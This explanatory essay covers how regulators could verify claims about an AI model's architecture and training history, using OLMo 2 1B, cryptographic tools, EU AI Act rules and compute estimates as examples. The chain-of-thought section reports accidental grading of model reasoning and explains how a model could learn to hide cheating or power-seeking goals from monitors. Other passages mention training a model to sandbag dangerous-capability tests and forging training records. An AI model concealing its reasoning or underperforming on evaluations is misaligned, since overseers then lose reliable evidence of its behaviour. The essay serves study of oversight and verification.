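# Verifying the architecture and training procedure of a deployed AI model

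## Models, training runs and what it means to verify a claim

Verifying the architecture and training procedure of an AI model means checking a developer's account of how it built the model: how large the model is, which operations it performs, what it started from and what kinds of training it went through. Typical claims are "dense, at most 100 billion parameters", "trained from scratch" and "no reinforcement learning phase". The developer trained the model and makes the claim, and the verifier, a regulator or someone acting for one, must decide whether to accept it. Some laws already call for developers to provide this kind of information. But a verifier often sees only the answers a model gives over the internet, and models with quite different architectures and training histories can give much the same answers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024)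 lists how to verify a model's architecture and training procedure as an open question.

### One model from start to finish

OLMo 2 1B is a small language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. It is a convenient example because Ai2 published the weights, training data, code and many intermediate versions, which companies rarely do for their best models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole OLMo 2 family.

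A model's architecture is the fixed sequence of operations, with their sizes, that turns an input into an output. In OLMo 2 1B, text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table turns each token into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the lists pass through 16 layers. In every layer an attention step adds to each token's list some information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward step then reworks each list on its own. After the last layer an output step gives a probability to every token that might come next. Walsh and colleagues write the attention half of a layer as

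h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x))

where x is what enters the layer and RMSNorm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Earlier OLMo models rescaled x before the attention step instead of after it. All of this fits into a short written definition. In *OpenLanguageModel* (2026), which presents a programming library for teaching, swapping one kind of attention for another changes one line of an otherwise identical layer.

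OLMo 2 1B is "dense", meaning that every layer uses all its weights on every token. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.8 billion per token. It would therefore exceed a limit of 10 billion parameters if the rule counted all of them, but not if it counted only those used per token.

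The architecture fixes the number of weights and where each one goes, but not their values. Ai2 drew the starting values at random from a bell curve with mean 0, standard deviation 0.02 and its tails cut off. "Trained from scratch" means starting from random values like these. Ai2 then pre-trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. In pre-training, the model predicts each next token in a text, the training program works out how each weight contributed to the error, and an update rule (the optimiser) shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Ai2 then trained the model on another 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, which it calls mid-training, while shrinking the size of the shifts to zero.

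A model at this point continues text but makes a poor assistant. Ai2 fine-tuned it on 866,138 prompts with model answers, then on pairs of answers in which another AI model had marked one as better, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers to problems, a program checks them, and only correct answers earn a reward. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the recipe, and in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* they describe two such stages for the 1B model, one on mathematics and instruction-following and one on mathematics alone. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 52.1 after fine-tuning to 59.0 after DPO and 68.3 after reinforcement learning. Its score on a set of safety tests fell from 93.2 to 87.6 over the same steps, so a regulator may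 well care which phases a model has been through. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines training in general as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights the previous phase left. A copy of the weights saved at any point in training is called a checkpoint.

To deploy the model, an operator loads the final weights on a server, wraps each user's message in a template that marks who is speaking, and runs the model once for every token of the reply. A commercial service may add hidden instructions and filters. Ai2's release includes neither, according to its model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B Instruct*. The weights may also change. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the page *OLMo 2 1B Instruct* offers a build for phones that compresses most weights to four bits each and takes up about 0.93 gigabytes. It has the same name, but its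 weights are no longer the ones Ai2 trained and tested. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) point out in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* that users behind an interface cannot tell such versions apart, and the operator can save money by running a cheaper one.

### Where the facts lie

| Fact about OLMo 2 1B | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| 16 layers, lists of 2,048 numbers | Architecture; the shapes in the weights file show it as well |
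| 16 attention heads per layer | Architecture only |
| The value of each weight after the last update | Weights only |
| 68.3 on GSM8K | Weights and architecture together: anyone who can run the model can measure it |
| Random starting weights | History |
| 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, in a certain order | History |
| Two stages of reinforcement learning | History |

Each attention step splits its work among 16 heads that run in parallel, but its largest tables of weights are 2,048 by 2,048 whether the code divides them into 16 heads or 32. Someone who had the weights file without the code could not tell from the tables' shapes how many heads there are, or where each layer rescales its numbers.

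A weights file doesn't record the model's training history, which is everything that happened before the last update. Developers have to publish that history separately, as the Instella-MoE developers did by releasing checkpoints, data mixtures and code for every major stage. Banaei and colleagues needed similar records to repeat OLMo 2 1B's mid-training. They started from the checkpoint at which the stage began, along with the optimiser's internal state, and reconstructed the order of the data from the random seed, the number that determined how it was shuffled. Even with good records, repeating the training may not produce exactly the same weights. Ai2 restarted OLMo 2 1B's early training from the official starting checkpoint, and warns in *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* of slight differences, because training at this scale is not fully deterministic.

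Training leaves traces in the weights, but they can be faint. Banaei and colleagues added thousands of documents to the repeated run and compared the result with Ai2's original, which was trained on the same data in the same order except for those documents. Very few outsiders could make a comparison that close. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the documents left out, their main test detected only 3.8% of the documents used once in training. Training on groups of documents was much easier to detect. Thirteen matched pairs, each with one document used and one held back, were enough to detect it four times out of five.

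### The four parts of a verifiable claim

Reuel and colleagues distinguish verification from assessment. Assessing a model means finding something out about it, such as what data it was trained on. Verification starts with a specific claim, such as that the model was trained on a particular dataset, and confirms or refutes it. A verifiable claim has four parts: an exact statement, the evidence offered for it, the people or things the verifier has to trust, and the probability of accepting the claim when it is false.

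Stating a claim exactly is harder than it looks. If Ai2 had stopped after DPO, whether the claim "no reinforcement learning phase" held would depend on the rule's definition of reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on preferences between answers, as a common kind of reinforcement learning also does, but it never rewards the model for new attempts. The claim "trained from scratch" is also ambiguous. OLMo 2 1B started from random numbers, but its mid-training data included mathematics problems written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and text reworded by Alibaba's Qwen2.5. A regulator who worries about models inheriting material from other models would want a narrower statement. The statement must also identify a particular file of weights, since the name "OLMo 2 1B" covers several.

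The evidence might be the weights, a training log, a set of test answers, a mathematical proof or an inspector's report. A developer's technical report is also evidence, but it is weak because accepting it means trusting the developer. Claims that contain "no" or "only" are especially hard to verify. Records of supervised fine-tuning can show that it happened, but they cannot rule out an unrecorded reinforcement learning stage afterwards. To rule that out, the verifier needs full accounting, meaning evidence that the records cover all the training and computing that took place.

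Verification always requires some trust. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025), which proposes auditing AI software by cryptographic proof, acknowledges that the verifier no longer depends on the developer's honesty but does depend on the cryptography being sound and on the mechanism that ties the proof to the right file. If the evidence comes from a chip, the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead.

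A cryptographic proof can make the chance of error negligible, while a statistical test may be wrong one time in twenty or a hundred. How much error is tolerable depends on how the result will be used. According to *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a detector's score for where an image came from can be good enough to decide which images a person should look at first, but still far too weak for a public accusation. The share of flags that are false also depends on how rare true cases are. If a verifier ran Banaei and colleagues' main test, which has a 1% false alarm rate, on a set of documents of which two in a thousand were in the training data, more than 99 of every 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

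### Grades of access

The evidence a verifier can get depends on its level of access. With black-box access, it can only send inputs and read outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and the standard black-box investigator in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) is an external regulator, who can get more access only if the model's holder cooperates. With full access, the verifier can also read the weights, the code and the training records.

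The terms for intermediate levels of access are less settled. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), grey-box access means a limited view of the model's insides, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. In *AI Forensics*, it means access to the logs, hidden instructions and other context that a company has when it runs someone else's model. The ambiguity of "white-box" matters more here. *AI Forensics* includes checkpoints, training data and the training pipeline, whereas *Expanding External Access* describes white-box access in terms of quantities that can be computed from the finished model. An evaluator with white-box access in the second sense could study every weight of OLMo 2 1B without seeing any record of how the model was trained.

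### Three tools for checking what one may not see

Developers have commercial and security reasons to refuse full access, so much of the work on verification focuses on methods that don't require it. Three tools appear often in this work.

A commitment is a short published code that fixes a file's content without revealing it, like a prediction kept in a sealed envelope until after the match. According to Balan and colleagues, it must be both hiding, so that the content stays secret, and binding, so that nobody can later pass off different content as the original. Commitments are usually built with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that changes completely if a single weight changes. Researchers already use plain hashes to identify models. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) identifies every OLMo checkpoint in its experiments by a hash. A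 plain hash is binding, but outsiders can test guesses against it, so a proper commitment mixes in a secret random number. A developer could commit to its weights and data on the day training ends and reveal them a year later to a regulator, who would check them against the commitment. The regulator would then know that the files had not changed in between, though not that they were genuine to begin with.

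A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Suppose Ann wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. Ben holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ann then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers are strong evidence that the colours differ, but Ben still does not know what colour either ball is. That small chance is the proof's soundness error, the fourth part of a verifiable claim. A developer could similarly commit to its model's weights and prove a statement such as "the model in this file has 16 layers". Many practical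 systems are sound only against a cheater with limited computing power, and Reuel and colleagues found that the resources needed to produce proofs are a serious obstacle for large models.

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it is running. The verifier has to trust the chip's maker and its protection against tampering, but not the company running the model. For a language model, the chip could sign each answer together with a hash of the weights and code that produced it. The verifier could then confirm that the answer came from the committed model without seeing the model itself. Reuel and colleagues thought this promising in theory, but in 2024 existing chips lacked the necessary firmware, and the overhead at the largest scales was a concern.

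### The open problem as of 2024

In their entry on verifying model properties, Reuel and colleagues list architecture, training procedures and performance metrics as things a developer might have to prove to a regulator. For performance, they cite existing methods. A verifier with full access can try formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system can or cannot respond in certain ways to certain inputs. Researchers have applied it to neural networks that keep drones from colliding, but it quickly requires too much computation for large models. Without full access, there are early zero-knowledge methods for proving a claimed score and for confirming that the weights in use are the ones an auditor examined.

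In their survey, Reuel and colleagues address verifying a model's architecture and training procedure in one sentence, which calls them "open questions" and offers no method. The sentence ends a passage about verifiers who have full access, so secrecy is not the only obstacle they have in mind. Elsewhere in the survey, they discuss several partial approaches to verifying training, such as repeating parts of a run from saved records, but report that attacks had already defeated some and that none had been made to work at the scale of the largest models. They also ask whether zero-knowledge proofs could show that a model meets a legal requirement without revealing its architecture, and how anyone could confirm that the deployed version is the one an auditor tested. In 2025, Balan and colleagues still knew of no working system that linked proofs all the way from the training data to the answer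 a user receives.

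## What a regulator might ask a developer to demonstrate

Developers make four kinds of claim about how they built a model, and each needs different evidence. A structural claim describes the finished model, such as "a dense transformer". A transformer is a network of attention and feed-forward layers like those in OLMo 2 1B. A bound limits a quantity, such as "at most 100 billion parameters" or "below 10^25 operations". A historical claim identifies the procedure that produced the weights. In a negative claim, the developer denies using something, such as a reinforcement learning phase or a particular set of copyrighted books.

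All four appear in proposals for regulating AI. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that signs statements about what the chips have computed. They want governments to be able to confirm that a model has a safer kind of architecture, that its developer did or did not use certain training techniques, or that its training took fewer than some number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up a training run.

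### From vague claims to testable ones

Developers usually word most of these claims too loosely to be tested. The table gives an example of each form of claim, with a stricter version. "File H" stands for the weights file with a particular hash.

| Form | Vague claim | A version that a verifier could test |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | "It is a dense transformer." | The program that answers users' requests runs file H through 16 layers of attention and feed-forward steps, and every token uses every weight in those layers. |
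| Bound | "It is below the compute threshold." | All the training that contributed to file H, from the first random values to the last update, took fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. |
| Historical | "We fine-tuned it from our own base model." | Running training program P from checkpoint A, on dataset D in the order fixed by seed S, gives weights that differ from those in file H by less than a stated amount. |
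| Negative | "There was no reinforcement learning phase." | No update that contributed to file H depended on a score for text that the model itself had generated. |

All the evidence for a structural claim exists at once, so a verifier who has the weights and the code can count the layers and read what the program does in each. The claim still needs careful wording. For example, a claim that every token uses every weight is false unless it is limited to the layers, because even in a dense model a token looks up only its own row of the embedding table. The claim also has to be about the program that answers users, because an operator could send easy questions to a smaller model under the same name.

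A bound on parameters is just as easy to check with full access, once the rule makes clear whether it counts all of them or only those used per token. A bound on training compute is much harder to check, because the weights file doesn't record how many operations went into it and the developer must also show that it left no training out of the total. But a developer can demonstrate a bound without revealing the exact figure, which Petrie and colleagues count as a benefit of their design. Rough evidence is also enough if the true figure is far from the limit. If the limit is 10^25 operations, an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of two is good enough for a developer who used 10^24, but not for one who used 8 × 10^24.

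Developers' publications commonly make historical claims, often worded so loosely that they could hardly be false. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes the company's reasoning models as "trained to reason through reinforcement learning" and mentions "advanced data filtering processes" that reduce personal information in the training data. Almost any amount of reinforcement learning or filtering would make these statements true. A testable claim about filtering would identify the filtering program, the dataset and the score above which the program removed a document. A regulator could then run the program on a sample of the documents used in training and check whether it removed any of them.

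To confirm a negative claim, a verifier has to check everything the claim covers, though a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The claim that a model was not trained on copyrighted set X also requires a definition of a match, because part of a book can enter the training data through a web page that quotes it or through text that another model wrote after training on the book. A developer could instead claim that no training example shared 50 or more consecutive words with any document on a published list. The regulator might prefer a different number, but both sides would know what the claim meant. Negative claims are hard to verify when they concern the past, but a verifier can check that no layer chooses between groups of weights by reading the finished program.

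### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to keep technical documentation that covers much of this. According to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed.

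Annex XI of the Act, in the text that the Council of the EU published in 2024, lists what the documentation must contain:

- the architecture and the number of parameters
- the design of the model and the training process, including the training methods, the main design choices with the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for
- the type and origin of the data, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points
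- the computing used in training, for example as a number of floating-point operations, with the training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

Developers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must also describe, where applicable, their adversarial testing, changes such as alignment and fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

Almost everything on this list concerns the model's structure or history. The annex does not require a developer to declare that its account of the training is complete, or to identify the weights by a hash. A developer could therefore file an accurate description that omitted a late stage of reinforcement learning, and a regulator could not detect the omission from the file alone, or tell which of several builds users were getting. The level of detail is also negotiable, since the annex requires information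 "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model".

The European Commission offers developers a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to demonstrate that they comply. Its Transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form* for the required information, with crosses marking who may see each item. Developers should give companies that build on the model the items marked for them without waiting for a request. They hand over the items marked for regulators only when the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for them. National authorities must request items through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose.

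The form is less useful for models that several developers have worked on. Under the Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), a company that fine-tunes someone else's model and becomes responsible for the result documents only its own modification. Small companies therefore don't have to describe training they know nothing about. But a regulator who wants the model's whole history has to combine two or more files and establish that the checkpoint at the end of one is the checkpoint at the start of the next. Recording the same hash in both files would establish this, but the annex doesn't require it.

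### Does anyone check?

The AI Office receives the documentation only on request, so nobody checks it routinely. Article 91 lets the Office demand documents and information. If these are not enough to assess whether a developer complies, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

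The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives the text as of July 2026, as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, and may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API lets other programs send requests to a model.) A developer that refuses access can be fined. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

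Source code would do much to settle a structural claim, provided that it is the code that actually runs. The wording is less helpful for historical claims, because it doesn't mention weights, checkpoints or training logs, and a developer could dispute whether "further appropriate technical means" covers them. The AI Office could instead ask for the records as documents under Article 91, but it would then have to decide whether they were genuine and complete. As of early October 2026, the Office had been able to enforce the rules on new models for only about two months.

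### Compute thresholds

The amount of computing used in training has greater legal consequences than anything else on the list. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations in total. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer must also evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other duties. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a trade-press account of the Commission's guidelines.

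There are two usual ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is an approximation. Each weight takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how the weight contributed to the error. The guidelines give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, for which the formula yields the stated 7.5 × 10^22. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should be the number of parameters used per token. Counting all of Instella-MoE's parameters instead would inflate the estimate almost sixfold.

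The second way starts from the hardware and multiplies the number of chips by their running time and speed. Another example in the guidelines is a one-billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, or roughly half its theoretical maximum.

A regulator can compare the two estimates. Suppose the developer of that one-billion-parameter model also reported using 4 trillion training tokens. The first formula would then give 2.4 × 10^22 operations, about 27 times fewer than the estimate from chip hours, and the regulator would want to know how the remaining chip time was used. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report for the Commission's research service, describe such comparisons as one of several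 options and as highly feasible. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

The comparison needs few resources and no new legal powers. But the developer supplies all the figures, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, and a developer that invents a consistent set will pass. To check the figures independently, the regulator would need access to the hardware, or records from the cloud companies that rent it out, and about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. The comparison would also miss any training run that the developer failed to declare. *Training Compute Thresholds*, discussed below, lists verifiability by outsiders as one of the advantages of compute, but for now outsiders can catch only careless errors and clumsy lies.

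People can also disagree about which operations belong in the total. A developer that uses another model to write training data might count the operations used to write the text, those used to train the model that wrote it, or neither. Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model being trained uses a great deal of computing to produce answers before any update. Erben and colleagues would count such computing when it is part of the training process. They also recommend that developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to a run, days or weeks before it starts. The total is only a forecast at that point, so the regulator has to check it after the run.

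### A training fact that test scores may miss

Regulators might care about a training procedure for its own sake, for example if it used copyrighted data. They might also need to know about the procedure to interpret other evidence, such as the chain of thought, which is the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes reading this working for signs of misbehaviour as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. It also reports a worry among researchers that the method may be fragile to changes in the training procedure.

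The worry is that a model could learn to hide cheating if the grader that scores its attempts during reinforcement learning, often another language model, can see its chain of thought. Suppose the model cheats on a programming task and mentions the cheating in its chain of thought. A grader that sees only the answer may miss the cheating and reward it, but anyone who reads the chain of thought can still find it. If the grader also sees the chain of thought and marks the attempt down, the model could learn to stop cheating, or it could learn to cheat without mentioning it. In the second case, anyone who later read its chains of thought would see no sign of the cheating.

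Developers who rely on chain-of-thought monitoring want to be able to claim that graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. This claim could be an important premise in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A testable version would be that no grader whose score affected an update to file H received any text from the model's chain of thought. This is a negative claim about the past, and it covers every grader in every training run that contributed to the model.

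OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought but broke it by accident. It disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new automated system had found graded chains of thought in some reinforcement learning runs for released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was not affected. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed chains of thought to graders in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Before discovering these mistakes, either company could have sincerely but wrongly assured a regulator that no grader saw the chains of thought.

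OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well the chains of thought could be monitored, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft before publication, mostly agreed. Its reviewer found it fairly persuasive that access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same result on the test, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer estimated that the investigation removed about 80% of the additional concern the accident had given him about deploying the models.

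The remaining concern is an effect that a test score can miss. OpenAI had used the affected grader on 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. The reviewer imagined that in one in a thousand of those, the model mentioned a goal of gaining power and the grader gave it a lower score for doing so. This would be about 15 attempts per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic error). In a very large training run, that might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing anything the monitorability test measures. The reviewer thought it unlikely that the training had suppressed concerning statements of this sort, and suggested a probability of about 3%.

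How seriously to take this scenario depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI used. OpenAI did not publish the amount, which is commercially sensitive. Its staff told the reviewer that they thought the scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons. He concluded that the post was reasonable if readers gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, and "absolutely not convincing" if they assumed it had selected its evidence to persuade them. A regulator doesn't have to assume the worst about every developer, but verification adds little to a developer's own assurances if it works only when the developer is already trusted.

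Even proof that no grader saw the chain of thought would not guarantee that the reasoning in it was informative. The Redwood review notes that training on final answers alone can also change the chain of thought, and that a new model can learn bad habits if it is trained on older models' outputs. The reviewer thought it very plausible that these effects were larger than the effect of the accidental grading.

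### Should regulators judge behaviour only?

Some people think regulators should not ask about training at all. They argue that what a model does is what harms people, whatever its size and history, so regulators should test its behaviour and leave engineering decisions to developers. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in September 2024, he described the key question as whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on the system's actual risks. The critic Sara Hooker has argued that compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability, since small models often outperform larger ones. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, makes a legal version of the objection. The AI Act started from a technologically neutral, context-dependent definition of AI systems, and CERRE regards the compute thresholds that lawmakers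 added for general-purpose models as a significant departure from it.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends the thresholds on narrower grounds, arguing that compute should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations should then inform which precautions are appropriate. Compute is useful for this because regulators can estimate it early, before there is a model to test. The Act also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds listed in Annex XIII, including benchmark results, the quality or size of the training data, and the number of users.

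This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds measure risk badly, as long as training compute and capability remain connected. Erben and colleagues saw no sign in 2025 that this had changed. But they warned that if developers began improving existing models mainly through further training that uses little compute, capabilities could advance a great deal while total compute hardly changed, and the thresholds would stop working. The case for asking about compute could therefore weaken over time.

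Even without that connection, a regulator would have reason to ask about other parts of training, because behavioural tests can mislead in ways that only facts about training would explain. Erben and colleagues note that a developer can train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and that a model may fail a test because the testers didn't find the right way to prompt it. Similarly, a clean chain of thought is good evidence only if training did not teach the model to produce one. Even a regulator that relied only on test results would need to know that the model it had tested was the one answering users, which is a claim about weights and code.

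## Why performance is easier to verify than architecture or training

A verifier can measure a model's performance by asking it questions and marking the answers. Architecture and training have no equally simple test, and secrecy is only part of the reason. The argument runs as follows:

1. Performance depends only on a model's input-output function, the rule that gives an output for every input, so a verifier can estimate it from a sample of answers.
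2. Models with different architectures can have the same input-output function.
3. Different training histories can end in the same weights.
4. A model's answers therefore cannot settle a claim about its architecture, and neither its answers nor its weights can settle a claim about its training.

### Estimating performance from a sample

Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly. The verifier draws n questions at random from a large pool and marks each answer right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the score on the sample is far from the model's true accuracy on the pool:

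P(|sample accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points and 99% confidence, ε is 0.02 and the right-hand side must be at most 0.01. This gives n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.02²), or about 6,600 questions. A margin of 1 point requires four times as many.

The formula doesn't depend on the model's size, architecture or training, so the same 6,600 questions are enough for OLMo 2 1B or for a model a thousand times larger. It also makes no difference whether the pool holds a million questions or a billion. The verifier needs only black-box access to the model.

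But the result is an average, which can hide rare failures and differences between groups. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) gives the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy hides much better results for white and male faces. To measure accuracy equally well for each of ten groups, the verifier would need about 6,600 questions per group. Rare failures are even harder to rule out, so a claim that a model never does something is hard to verify even when it concerns behaviour. If a model gave no dangerous answers to 6,600 questions, the verifier could be 99% confident that it gives them less than about 0.07% of the time. A service that received a million such questions a day might still give hundreds of dangerous answers.

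A developer might also claim that its model is close to the best possible for a given task and type of model. A sample of the model's answers can't show this, because a better model might exist that nobody has found. The verifier could search for one, but that would repeat the developer's work. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021) proposed a less demanding method called probably approximately correct (PAC) verification. As Reuel and colleagues summarise it, a weak verifier questions a strong prover to test whether the prover's model has a low loss compared with the best possible model. (Loss measures a model's error, so lower is better.) For some types of model, though not all, the verifier needs much less data for this than it would need to learn a good model itself. Reuel and colleagues regard scaling the method to today's large models as an open challenge. The method also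 tests only the result, which the prover could have reached by any kind of training.

### Different networks with the same outputs

Two very small networks are enough to show that outputs don't determine architecture. Let r(z), a common operation in neural networks, equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise.

Network A: output = r(x) + r(−x)

Network B: output = r(r(x) + r(−x))

Networks A and B both turn any number into its absolute value. They use a function r that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. If the input is −3, network A adds r(−3), which is 0, and r(3), which is 3, to get 3. Network B does the same and then applies r again, which changes nothing because the sum is never negative. Network A has one hidden layer and four weights, while network B has two hidden layers and five weights. A verifier could try every number without learning which network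 it was testing.

Larger models allow similar constructions. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks, called "experts", and the layer outputs a weighted average of their results. If all the experts were copies of one block, the layer would give the same output as a dense layer made of that block alone, whichever experts the router chose. A model's answers therefore can't prove that it is dense.

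A model's answers can't prove an upper limit on its size. A developer can add any number of units to a network and multiply their outputs by zero, and the larger network will answer every question exactly as before. Answers could in principle refute a claim of "at most 100 billion parameters", because a network with too few parameters can't hold the information needed to give certain sets of answers.

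Nobody would build a commercial model with identical experts or useless units, since they would waste memory and computing. Real architectures leave different traces in a model's outputs and response times, which outsiders can sometimes detect. These traces are useful evidence when a developer isn't trying to hide anything, but weaker when it is, because it may be able to remove or imitate them.

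Anyone who can read the programs for networks A and B can tell them apart immediately, but full access to the finished model is much less helpful for verifying a claim about how it was trained.

### Different histories with the same weights

A model with a single weight, w, could learn to predict a number by moving w halfway towards the average of each batch, the group of training examples used for one update. If w starts at 0 and the batch is 2 and 4, the average is 3 and w becomes 1.5. A batch of 1 and 5 gives the same result, as does starting w at 1 and training on the single number 2. A regulator could not work out from the final weight, 1.5, which data the developer used or where w started.

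Even in models with billions of weights, training on different data can produce nearly the same weights, because most training averages over batches and different batches can have similar averages. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) used this to question claims of "unlearning", in which a developer says it has removed the influence of someone's data from a model. People in the EU can demand that companies delete their data, so these claims may have legal consequences.

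Let σ² be the total variance of the updates that single examples would produce, and b the number of examples in a batch. The chance that a random batch produces an update at least ε away from the average update is at most

σ² / (bε²)

which shrinks towards zero as the batch grows. Two large batches from the same source will therefore almost always produce nearly the same update, even if they have no examples in common, just as two large opinion polls of the same country give similar results with different respondents.

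Thudi and colleagues applied this to training records that list the checkpoint and the batch at every step. They define forging as keeping the checkpoints but replacing the data. A record passes their test if repeating each step reproduces the next checkpoint within a set tolerance. They proved that, for any tolerance above zero, almost any dataset can be enlarged until a completely separate dataset could replace it at every step and the record would still pass. The proof assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and keep drawing new examples from the same source.

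They also tried forging on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They chose an image to remove, took a batch that contained it, generated random batches without it, and kept the one that most closely reproduced the recorded update. With batches of 1,000 images, the distance between the recorded and forged weights (the square root of the sum of their squared differences) was about 10^-6. When they drew the substitutes from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the distance was still below 10^-4.

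### How good are the forgeries?

A difference of 10^-6 is suspicious if honest repetitions agree more closely than that. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this agreement using four small models with up to 5.7 million parameters. Honest repetitions can differ because a chip may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. For a digit-recognising network like the one in the earlier experiment, the differences were about 10^-8 on the same type of chip and about 10^-7 between two types, so an error of 10^-6 stands out.

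When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, its errors were at least 10,000 times the largest difference from honest repetition in two of the three number formats tested, and 100 times in the least precise one. Replacing one example in a large batch was easier. Some of these forgeries were about as close as an honest repetition, but others were nearly 100,000 times further off. The forger also has to succeed every time the example appears, including early in training, when a single example often has a large effect on the weights.

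An exact forgery would leave no error to detect. Suliman and colleagues proved that when a batch contains only one example, no two different examples give the same update in a fully connected network, where every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. With larger batches, infinitely many exact substitutes can exist, but they may not be valid data. For example, a substitute image might need pixel values outside the range of 0 to 255. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that finding valid substitutes may be computationally infeasible.

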